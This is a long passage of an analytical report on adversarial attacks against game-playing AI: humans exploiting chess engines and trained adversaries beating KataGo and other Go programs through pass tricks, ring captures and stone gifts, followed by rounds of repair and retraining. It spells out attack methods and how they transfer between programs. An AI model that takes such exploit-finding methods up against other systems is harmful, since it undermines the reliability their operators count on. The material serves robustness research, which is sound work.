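| Year | Aegon | Harvard Cup |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 53–43 | |
| 1989 | Clear human win | 13½–2½ |
| 1991 | | 12–4 |
| 1992 | | 18–7 |
| 1993 | 93½–98½ | 27–9 |
| 1994 | 114–114 | 29½–18½ |
| 1995 | Clear computer win | 23½–12½ |

Müller and Schaeffer warn that the Aegon results aren't a valid experiment, because the players and programs changed from year to year. The Harvard Cup, where the human share of the points fell from 84% to 65%, is easier to interpret. Developers worked through endgames and common middlegame positions, added what they learned, and brought a better version the next year, so the engines didn't need to learn during a game. The old methods could then backfire. In 1995 Susan Polgar, soon to be women's world champion, followed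 the standard advice to simplify into an endgame and wait for the computer to make a mistake, and lost to MChess Pro.

Developers sometimes responded within days. In Copenhagen in 1993, the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen beat a prototype of Deep Blue by trading off its knights, which left it with two bishops in a position with few of the open lines that bishops need. The machine had no instruction to exchange pawns and open the position. Its programmers made adjustments, and Larsen drew the other three games. They had also fixed an error in how the machine used its time, so its better results may not have come only from countering Larsen's trick.

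### Trial and error against Rybka

Closing the position could still work against a top engine in 2008. Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, beat Rybka, then the leading engine, in a game with three minutes per player. Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, recalls watching such games live, though he warns that his memory is a little shaky. Strong players first managed to draw by closing the position, then found ways to win through trial and error, because the engine kept repeating the mistakes of earlier games.

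Nakamura let Rybka advance its pawns until they were completely blocked, then gave up both his rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka now had more material but could not break through, and the game was heading for a draw under the fifty-move rule, which applies when neither side has captured anything or moved a pawn for fifty moves. A draw counts as zero, so an engine that scores its position above zero will avoid one if it can. Rybka made a serious mistake by pushing a pawn to keep the game going. Nakamura eventually broke through and gave checkmate on move 271.

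He had found a flaw in how the engine weighed material against a draw, and he could exploit it without memorizing a particular sequence of moves, which makes it more worrying than a single lucky line. But the game is famous because it was unusual, and Copeland doesn't count the failed attempts. Rybka was also very short of time near the end, so the same plan might have won less often in slower games.

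### Kramnik had a copy and Kasparov did not

Two world champions played engines under very different terms. Before Vladimir Kramnik's match with Deep Fritz in Bahrain, his assistant received a copy of the program in August 2001, and the final version was to follow in September. An arbiter would use test positions to check that the program at the match behaved like the one tested beforehand. These details come from the organizers' answers to questions about the conditions, which Laight (2001) copied to a computer chess forum in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*.

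Deep Fritz was frozen apart from its opening book, the stored opening moves that an engine plays without calculating. Between games, its team could switch to other lines already in the book and add up to ten ply (five moves by each side) of new analysis. Some of these details may have changed by the time of the match in October 2002.

One question for the organizers was what would stop Kramnik from finding hundreds of wins at home and repeating eight of them in Bahrain. They replied that a repeat might work only once, because the Fritz team could choose a different opening for each game. Kramnik could still use his copy of Fritz to learn what kinds of position it played badly. He took a 3–1 lead, then blundered a piece in the fifth game and lost the sixth after sacrificing material, and the match ended 4–4. The early lead is consistent with good preparation, but four games are too few to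 show that studying the copy produced it.

Garry Kasparov had no copy of Deep Blue. In their first match, in 1996, he lost the opening game, worked out the machine's weaknesses as he played, and won 4–2. IBM then improved the machine in secret for the rematch in May 1997. Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that IBM had doubled its speed and had employed the grandmaster Joel Benjamin full-time since August 1996 to test it and add to its chess knowledge. Benjamin was in effect a red team, since he had often finished first in the Harvard Cup and had a reputation for knowing how to beat computers.

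The 1997 match rules seem to have allowed IBM to change Deep Blue between games. In *DB Tweaking Between Games*, Gherrity (1997) quotes a rule that let IBM replace hardware or software even during a game, as long as it was not Kasparov's turn. Gherrity found no rule against adjustments between games. According to *Man vs Machine*, on Kasparov's website, IBM's team reprogrammed the machine between games.

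Accounts conflict on whether the Deep Blue team changed the program between games of the 1996 match. Gherrity recalls the team saying it had been unable to change the program's settings. But in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, when asked about reports of tinkering after the first game, Murray Campbell of IBM replied only that it had made no difference.

Kasparov wrote afterwards that his anti-computer strategy had worked perfectly in the first game of the rematch "but never again for the rest of the match". He lost the match 3½–2½. Reprogramming could explain the change, but so could other events that Schaeffer and Plaat describe. In the second game, Kasparov aimed for a closed position, and Deep Blue outplayed him in it. He resigned when he could still have forced a draw, and was badly shaken when his team told him. Schaeffer and Plaat think that he played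 better chess overall but failed to use his chances. We therefore can't tell from the match whether changes between games fixed the weakness he had found, and Benjamin's months of testing may well have mattered more.

### Opening books and book learning

An engine is most predictable in the opening, where it looks up its moves in a book. In the 1990s, some programmers exploited this by preparing "killer" books against particular rivals. They looked for lines in which the rival's own book led it into a position it would lose, then stored the winning moves.

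Other programmers responded with book learning, in which the program records how each opening turned out and plays the losing ones less often or not at all. Suppose an engine chooses at random among ten openings, and a rival has prepared a certain win against three of them. Over 100 games, an engine without book learning will lose about 30 to these prepared wins. An engine that drops an opening after its first loss will lose at most three until the rival prepares something new. The Fritz team's right to switch openings in Bahrain gave it much the same protection, with people deciding instead of the program.

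Book learning lets an engine store moves but doesn't change how it evaluates positions. It protects well against an opponent who repeats an earlier game, but it would have done little against Nakamura's plan, which relied on reaching a certain kind of position and could start from many openings.

People also attacked opening books by playing unusual moves, so that the engine had to play without its book. Alexander Shabalov tried this on the second move of a 1994 Harvard Cup game against WChess, which then outplayed him. Kasparov may have lost his rematch with Deep Blue by relying on a gap in its book. On the seventh move of the last game, he allowed a strong piece sacrifice. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he knew about the sacrifice but expected Deep Blue to retreat, because he assumed his move wasn't in its book. Deep Blue sacrificed the piece,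 and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat had guessed instead that he played two moves in the wrong order.

### A knight ahead and still losing

Kramnik lost his second match against Deep Fritz in 2006. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he estimates that humans stopped having any chance against the best programs around 2010. Since then, the interesting contests have been odds games, in which the engine starts without one or more of its pieces.

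LeelaKnightOdds is a version of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero tuned to play without one of its knights. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler reported in 2024 that it had scored 92% over 1,123 online games that it started without its queenside knight. Its opponents were strong club players and masters, with an average rating of 2389.

In May 2025 LeelaKnightOdds beat Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14–2. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, called this a demolition. Each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move. Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost 13, including ten in a row (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Kaufman, a chess master and programmer, thought Nakamura would have done better with some opening preparation and less talking to his audience. He also suggested that a knight would be about the right handicap at ten minutes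 plus five seconds per move, so the score partly reflects the speed of the games.

A perfect opponent who starts a knight ahead would almost certainly win every game, however well Leela played. The game value for Leela is then −1 instead of 0, and its exploitability is 0 because no program could do better from that position against that opponent. One of the best players in the world won one game in 16. He had turned a win against Rybka into a method 17 years earlier, but he couldn't do the same with his first-game win against Leela.

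People have done better with larger handicaps. Nakamura drew a match of even faster games in which Leela played without its queen. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Leela beat Nakamura 9½–4½ when it played without a rook, although it was running on better hardware by then. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for a strong titled player who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive games when Leela gave up its queen for a knight. By March 20, 2026, that challenge had ended and a new one was starting in which Leela played without both knights.

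Engines still misjudge some blocked positions. In April 2025 Stockfish, another top engine, rated its position against Leela as almost certainly won. Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress, a setup the stronger side cannot break into. McShane notes that people can easily see why it holds. The game was drawn after 132 moves, but Stockfish won the match. This weakness is related to the one Nakamura used, but it has become much harder for people to exploit because they first have to survive long enough to reach such a position.

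Chess engines also get some protection from draws, which Go as usually played does not have. A bad misjudgment may turn a win into a draw and lose the engine only half a point. To beat a chess engine, an attacker has to find a mistake large enough to lose the game, or several smaller ones in the same game.

The human record provides little evidence of what a trained attacker could do with a frozen copy of a modern engine. Nakamura played 16 blitz games, while Timbers and colleagues used about 205 million training examples (100,000 steps of 2,048 each). Their failure against the better chess agents is evidence about one method with one training budget. It is less persuasive because the same kind of attacker went from winning a minority of its Go games to winning around 90% when it could begin on weakened versions of its opponent.

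## Does an exploit learned on one fixed copy work elsewhere? The Go attacks

Wang and colleagues documented their attack on KataGo in unusual detail and released their code and many game records, so others could try the same ideas on other programs. The results bear on whether a method learned against one frozen copy works against anything else, a question the chess record leaves open.

### Enough Go to follow the attacks

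Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Stones never move, so a player has to save a group in danger by gaining liberties, connecting it to a safe group or capturing some of the stones around it.

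A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side gets a point for every stone it has on the board and every empty intersection it surrounds. White gets extra points for moving second, 6.5 in these experiments.

Players often leave doomed stones on the board because capturing them would gain nothing. When two people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs that play each other need a fixed rule instead.

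### An opponent that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues introduced adversarial policies using simulated robots. In their game between a runner and a blocker, the blocker that had trained alongside the runner stopped it in 47% of games. The adversary stopped the runner in 86%, although it only lay on the ground in contorted positions while the runner fell over.

Blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of the time, so an unfamiliar opponent alone did not cause the runner's losses. The researchers then hid the adversary from the runner by replacing its observed position with a constant, typical value. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, but it did worse than before against the normal blocker, which now stopped it 78% of the time. The adversary's wins had depended on the runner seeing its position, and it had learned almost nothing about blocking.

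### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues took this method to Go, where the victim is far stronger and can look ahead before it moves. The adversary trained by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas KataGo had trained by playing itself. It learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Its network started with random weights and had six blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network.

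A Go program usually picks its moves by growing a tree of possible continuations, and in self-play it uses one network to suggest moves for both sides. The adversary's search used two. On KataGo's turns, it drew a reply at random from the probabilities that KataGo's own network gave. On its own turns, it followed the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + N(c)).

V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions examined after c, and p(c) is the probability that the adversary's network assigns to c. N is the number of positions examined from the current one onward, N(c) is the number of those that follow c, and α is a constant. The first term favors moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favors moves that the search has seldom tried but to which the network assigns a high probability.

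This procedure predicts KataGo's moves as if it played directly from its network, without searching. Predicting them exactly would require running KataGo's full search at each of its turns, which would take too much compute for a long training run. When KataGo did search, the adversary was therefore planning with a wrong model of its opponent, and it had to learn traps that worked despite the error.

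Like Timbers and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used a curriculum of gradually stronger victims. Their main adversary started against an early, small version of KataGo with no search. Each time it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version, playing 11 versions in all. They then kept the strongest network as the victim and raised its search from 2 visits per move to 131,072, mostly by doubling. The adversary had to reach a 75% win rate before each increase.

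The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of the 56.6 million used to train KataGo. It still used 14% as much computation as KataGo's training because its later opponents searched heavily. Much of that computation brought small gains. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and one trained with 4.7% won about 65%.

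### Passing too early

The first adversary this method produced secured one corner and let KataGo surround the rest of the board. It placed a few weak stones inside KataGo's area and then passed. KataGo passed in reply, which ended the game.

Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard rule set for computer Go, an empty region belongs to a player only if it touches no stones of the other color. KataGo's version first removes stones that could not survive under any sequence of moves, but the adversary's weak stones could have survived if KataGo had never answered them. Suppose White has 60 stones around 200 empty points, and Black has a corner worth 90 points and 11 weak stones scattered so that every empty region in White's area touches one. Human players would remove the 11 stones, and White would win by 271 points to 90, before White's 6.5-point bonus for moving second. KataGo's version leaves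 the stones on the board and gives the 200 empty points to nobody, so Black wins by 101 points to 66.5, bonus included.

In a sample of 250 games in which KataGo played without search, it passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its average lead at about 135 points, but it was one pass away from losing by an average of 86 points.

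Many Go players thought this was a technicality. In the online discussion of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, commenters pointed out that KataGo would have won these games under any rules that people use. Some suspected that the researchers had tested KataGo under rules it had not trained on, but one of them withdrew the claim after checking the definitions. KataGo trains on many rule sets and receives the current rules as an input, and the test rules were at least as common in its training as any others. Wang and colleagues had also turned off the options that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents.

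Other critics objected that a little search is enough to stop the attack, because the search shows what happens if both sides pass. Even an adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly, and did well at 8 visits, won only 8% of games at 16 visits.

Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

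However, the patch created a new weakness. In Go standoffs called seki, whoever moves first loses stones, and a program that may not pass can be forced to move first. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs against the patched KataGo, but that adversary lost to the original. Any later attack found against the patched program therefore needed testing on the unpatched one as well.

### The cyclic attack

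Training against the patched KataGo produced a second strategy. The adversary builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until KataGo can no longer save it. The adversary captures the ring, and KataGo loses too many points to win the game.

Kellin Pelrine, the expert Go player on the research team, describes a typical win by the adversary in *Game analysis*, a page on the team's website. The adversary opened badly, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. The adversary began the small group at move 20. From move 74 it worked on the encirclement for more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with moves that someone who had played Go for a few months might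 find.

KataGo's estimates can also change sharply near the end. In another game on the same page, its estimate of its own chance of winning was 91% at move 248, less than 1% at move 250 and more than 99% at move 254. The adversary captured the ring at move 273.

The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, slightly more than against the patched version, so it did not rely on the patch. It won 82% of games at one million visits and 72% at ten million, but each of these figures comes from only 50 games, and the 95% confidence interval for the 72% runs from about 58% to 83%.

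More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Pelrine picked ten positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1,600 visits, each its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. He then picked five positions that KataGo had misplayed with a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five with a billion visits.

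The adversary had learned to set deeper traps for opponents that searched more. In a sample of games against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves before it happened. In games between an earlier version of the adversary and KataGo at 1,600 visits, the average was 6.4 moves.

### Better than KataGo and worse than an amateur

Players of Go and chess usually measure strength with Elo ratings, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference d between two players' ratings:

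P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a rating difference of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with only 512 visits would be rated about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human player. If ratings predicted the results between any two players, an adversary that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits would be rated above 5,100, and even the best human would have almost no chance against it.

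The adversary loses to amateurs. Tony Wang won games against it as a novice, and the team also let the public play it for a month on the online Go server KGS. It played more than 2,300 games there and ended up ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade.

Elo ratings assume that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The adversary, KataGo and a human amateur form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors instead. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to the amateur, who has no chance against KataGo in normal play. Gleave and colleagues had found a similar reversal with the blinded runner, which did worse than the sighted one against a normal blocker but far better against an adversarial one.

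To set up its trap, the adversary has to give its opponent most of the board, so it loses badly if the trap fails. Weak players may escape partly because they play inefficiently. Midway through training, before the adversary had settled on rings, it got worse at beating an early, much weaker version of KataGo while improving against the strongest one. The team's expert examined the games and concluded that the early version was no better at recognizing the danger. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack.

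This makes average strength a poor guide to robustness. David Wu, KataGo's creator, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Years of play without an exploit

Although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse their games, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did. Go players already knew that programs misjudged some positions, such as ladders, which are long chases across the board that people learn to read as beginners. KataGo's developers had added special code to handle ladders.

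The pass attack does not win games under human scoring. *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* suggests that people would otherwise have found and fixed the weakness long before. The attack involving rings would have worked under human rules too, but large rings are very rare in ordinary games because someone trying to play well has no reason to give away most of the board to create one.

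The adversary was rewarded for any win, however strange, and had no bias toward good play. KataGo's users had tested it against opponents who were trying to play good Go, and hardly any of them were searching systematically for a way to make it fail. Three years without a known exploit were therefore weak evidence that KataGo was robust.

### The trained adversary against other programs

An exploit can spread when the trained adversary plays a new program unaided, when a person learns the idea and uses it, or when other people reproduce it on programs they choose. The table shows the results for which Wang and colleagues or their website give a count.

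| Attacker | Victim | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary | KataGo, 4,096 visits | 973 of 1,000 |
| Trained adversary | Leela Zero, 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 |
| Trained adversary | ELF OpenGo, 80,000 visits | 5 of 142 |
| Pelrine | JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on KGS | 14 of 15 |
| Pelrine | Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | 6 of 9 |

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are open-source programs that learned by self-play, and both are superhuman at these settings. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, down from 97.3%. The confidence intervals for these two rates overlap (roughly 3% to 12% and 1.5% to 8%), so they don't show which program is more vulnerable.

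Even these few wins are evidence of a flaw. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang pointed out that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would have a rating of about 3,245, which would put them in the top 250. The adversary plays like a novice, so it could hardly have won by ordinary means. Its wins against both programs came from capturing ring-shaped groups of stones.

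One reason for the drop is that the adversary's search still predicted the replies of KataGo's network, so Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo kept making moves that the search had not predicted. Another possible reason, suggested by an experienced Go player who commented on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, is that the adversary had memorized particular sequences for setting up a ring against KataGo, and these work less well when the opponent answers differently.

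The adversaries also specialized against particular versions of KataGo. At one stage of training, the pass adversary won more than 90% of its games against both the latest KataGo network and an older, weaker one, neither of which used search. After further training against the latest network, its win rate stayed near 100% against that network but fell to about 22% against the older one. A finished adversary's win rate against a different version can therefore be a misleading measure of that version's vulnerability, even when the two versions share a design and a developer.

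### A person who learned the idea

Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games, then played it without computer help. He set up a small group for the program to surround. Once the program's stones formed a ring, or nearly did, he surrounded them loosely and made the capture certain before the program began to defend. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

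He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The bot's operator had no connection with the research team, but the bot ran a customized version of KataGo. These games therefore show that a person can carry out the attack under normal playing conditions, but they are weaker evidence about whether it works on a different program.

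The games against Leela Zero are a better test of that. Pelrine won six of nine at 4,096 visits, according to the team's page *Human games*, and he also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. With only nine games, the confidence interval for his win rate is wide, from about 35% to 88%, but even the lower end is well above the adversary's win rate against Leela Zero. The comparison is imperfect because Leela Zero had about ten times as many visits against the adversary as in those nine games.

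Pelrine understood why the trap worked, so when a program played an unexpected move, he could look for another route to the same kind of position. The adversary could not do this because its network was fixed and its search still predicted KataGo's replies, even against other programs. In the terms used for language models, Pelrine was an adaptive attacker and the adversary was close to a static attack.

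### Reproductions on other programs

Players outside the research team soon used the cyclic attack too, and Wang and colleagues list their successes against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. FineArt's developers have not released its network, so nobody else could have trained an adversary on a copy of it. A human player can therefore learn an attack developed on an open program and use it against a closed one.

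These reproductions come without success rates. Enthusiasts tend to publish the games they win, which doesn't show how many attempts failed or how strong the program's settings were. For some other programs, there is only evidence that they misjudge prepared positions. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings and reported that all of them made the same enormous errors as KataGo. A video showed similar errors by FineArt and Golaxy. This is weaker evidence than a won game, because a program can misjudge a position that it would seldom allow to arise. The team's later page *Vision transformer* nevertheless includes Golaxy among the programs on which cyclic attacks work.

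### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu has proposed that the programs above, though built by different people, fail in the same way because they all use convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between neighboring points. To count the liberties of a long group, such a network has to relay partial totals from stone to stone over many layers.

A simplified version shows how this can go wrong. Number the stones in a group from 1 to n, let ℓ_i be the number of liberties next to stone i, and suppose that each stone adds its own liberties to the total it receives from the stone before it:

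m_i(t + 1) = ℓ_i + m_{i−1}(t),

where m_i(t) is stone i's total after t layers, and every total starts at zero. If the stones form a line, stone 1 receives nothing, and the total at stone n settles at the correct number. If they form a ring, stone 1 receives the total from stone n, and the count never settles. After the message has gone round k times, each total is k times the true number of liberties. For a ring of 20 stones with 5 liberties, the count would be 5 after 20 layers and 10 after 40, so a group close to capture would look comfortable.

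A network could avoid the error by tracking which stones it had already counted, but that method is harder to learn. The simpler method works in nearly every game, so training does little to replace it.

Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. He had found that the misjudgment went away when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group stayed surrounded. Wang and colleagues got similar results by swapping the color of a single stone, which changed KataGo's evaluation dramatically without changing who was winning. These tests are good evidence that the ring causes the error, but weaker evidence about the counting method, because nobody had traced it inside the network. The team later found that a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, was also vulnerable, so convolution can't be the whole explanation.

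KataGo's underlying weakness carried over to other programs better than the policy trained to exploit it. Against Leela Zero, the trained adversary won about one game in 16, while a person who had studied the adversary's games won two out of three. Leela Zero's developers would have been falsely reassured if they had tested their program only with the adversary.

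## Do repairs hold against the next attacker? Retrained Go programs

After Wang and colleagues published their attack, David Wu knew what KataGo had to learn. He began retraining it in December 2022, and over the next 18 months researchers trained new attackers against the improved versions. Their results show how well a repair holds up when the attacker can adapt to it.

### The first repair

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions he had written by hand, based on the cyclic attack. He did not supply the correct moves, so KataGo had to learn them by playing. When Go players online found other positions that KataGo misplayed, Wu added those too.

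By May 2023 the repair seemed to work against the original adversary. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, that month's network, which had 60 blocks of layers, beat that adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, this time against the new network. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The original had won 97% at the same setting against the 40-block network of June 2022.

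The repair therefore stopped the old attack almost completely and halved the success rate of an attacker that adapted to it. But the adapted attacker still won nearly half its games using a single strategy, against a program that no human can beat in normal play.

### A gift of two stones

Tseng and colleagues next attacked the strongest KataGo network of December 2023. The 18-block network had a newer design and had been through a year of this retraining. To encourage a different kind of attack, they started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary, saved before it learned to build rings. They trained it for about 1,700 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor). The adversary won 91% of games against the network playing at 512 visits, although they estimate that the network is already superhuman at 64.

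In Go, a group is permanently safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. In the new attack, which doesn't involve rings, the adversary leaves a group on the board with too few eyes to survive. KataGo could ignore the group, but instead adds a stone next to one of its own stones inside it, and the adversary captures both.

KataGo can't make its usual recapture of one stone, because that would recreate the board as it stood before the gift, and the rules in these games forbid any move that repeats an earlier board position. The adversary uses the extra turn to make a second eye, which brings its dead group back to life. Some versions of this rule forbid a repeat only if the same player is also due to move. Under those, KataGo could recapture, and its gift would be pointless but harmless.

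In one game on the project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, by move 24 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when the adversary could not yet profit. Its gift at move 344 revived one of the adversary's groups, and another at move 366 decided the game.

Wu described the weakness in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. Which repetition rule is used affects the best move in far fewer than 1% of positions, and the same shape often appears in real games where the gift does no harm. When he changed the rule, the network's predictions did not change. He called the error a blind spot of only two or three moves, which is why a little more search fixes it. The adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits.

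The gift adversary was also highly specialized. It won no games against the June 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits. But Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so they probably had the weakness too, but the adversary had not learned to lead them into those positions.

### Rings again

Tseng and colleagues also fine-tuned the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, repeatedly replacing its opponent with newer KataGo networks. They called the result the continuous adversary. It still captured rings, and it won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

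In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift and continuous adversaries to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero wins in 200 games at 512 visits, and the continuous adversary's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, the big adversary, which builds larger rings and beat the repaired network in most of their games.

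The table shows each new attacker's results against the network it was trained to beat. The last column gives the attacker's total training computation as a share of KataGo's, including the computation used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

| KataGo network | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, 40 blocks | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
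| May 2023, 60 blocks | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023, 18 blocks | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023, 18 blocks | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023, 18 blocks | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, 18 blocks | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024, 18 blocks | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(Wang and colleagues put the original attack at 14% of KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues' figure is lower because they estimate that KataGo cost more to train.)

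Retraining defeated every attack that Wu knew about, and no later attacker matched the original's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. But from one release to the next, new cyclic attackers won more often at that visit count (47%, then 65%, then 75%) and needed less extra training (about 1,150 GPU-days, then 1,100, then 293).

The researchers stopped the three runs at different points, so the runs don't show that KataGo was becoming easier to attack. Tseng and colleagues think the continuous adversary learned slowly because it faced a long series of opponents and happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack. The big adversary's results support this. Although the big adversary had not trained against the December 2023 network, it won 35% of games against that network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary.

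People could still use some of these attacks. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the continuous adversary's method. With the big adversary's method, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit, and failed at 256 and 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

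Wu's repairs used a small share of KataGo's training games and a limited set of positions. A defender might do better by repeating the cycle of attack and retraining until the attacker finds no new exploits. Tseng and colleagues tried this with nine rounds of iterated adversarial training, starting from the June 2022 network and the original adversary.

In each round, the researchers trained the defender with the attacker frozen. The defender played 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. They then froze the defender and trained the attacker until it won reliably or used up its computing budget. After the ninth repair, they trained a ninth attacker but did not repair the defender again.

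Each defender soon beat the attacker it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and with 16 visits or more it could usually beat all the earlier attackers too. The repairs somewhat reduced general playing strength. At 4,096 visits each, the June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defender, which was still clearly superhuman.

The final attacker nevertheless won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Like all the attackers in the series, it captured rings. It got the defender to surround a small, compact group, whereas some earlier attackers had used large groups or placed them elsewhere on the board. These attacks are similar enough that a person who knew how to stop one would almost certainly know how to stop the others.

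The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly against their defenders once those used 16 visits or more, but the ninth attacker beat the same defenders even at 4,096 visits. A developer who saw only those three attackers' results might have wrongly concluded that the repairs were working. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had become stuck refining weak versions of the attack.

### Attackers from outside the series

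The ninth attacker had learned from a long series of defenders that an outsider might never see. For a fairer test, Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers with access to the final defender but none of the earlier ones.

The first, the atari adversary, started from the same early network as the gift adversary. (A stone is in atari if the opponent can capture it on the next move.) It leaves many of its own stones in atari while KataGo builds a long ring. The ring includes bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a gap between them that an opponent normally cannot separate. The adversary threatens to split one of these joints. KataGo fills the gap, which uses up the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the adversary's stones in atari.

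The atari adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with only 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Its win rate at 256 visits had passed 60% after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary learned to exploit the unrepaired KataGo. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4% of games, and further training brought little improvement.

The second outsider, the stall adversary, began its games by passing several times. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. When it played Black, this opening relied on a setting that stopped the defender from passing in reply. A pass in reply would have ended the game at once, with White ahead on bonus points. Tseng and colleagues think that without this setting the attacker would have learned a different cyclic attack.

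These results are fairly encouraging for someone who uses the final defender with plenty of search. After nine rounds of repair, attacks that took little compute still worked at 512 visits, but both attackers trained from outside the series had almost no success at 4,096. The original adversary, by contrast, quickly went on to beat the unrepaired KataGo at high visit counts.

The low win rates don't show that the defender is safe at 4,096 visits, because the ninth attacker won 59% of games at that setting. An attacker's progress is also hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. It's unclear whether the atari adversary would have done the same with more training.

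### What counts as robust

Whether the final defender is robust depends on the definition of "robust". Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions, which they apply to Go but think could be used for other AI systems.

A program is human-robust if it doesn't make serious mistakes that an ordinary skilled player would avoid. The test uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about a game and may hand some of the program's decisions to such a player. If the player could, without hindsight, consistently and intentionally get a much better result, the program is not human-robust. The player has to act intentionally because beginners sometimes save a threatened group by accident, with moves they would stop making as they improved.

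Every program in the study fails this test. An amateur could defend against the attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. Against the gift attack, the amateur would only need to avoid offering the gift.

Training-compute robustness measures how much computation it takes to train a successful attacker. For a program π and a level p, it is

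C_p(π) = min { cost(T) : the attacker produced by T beats π in at least a share 1 − p of games },

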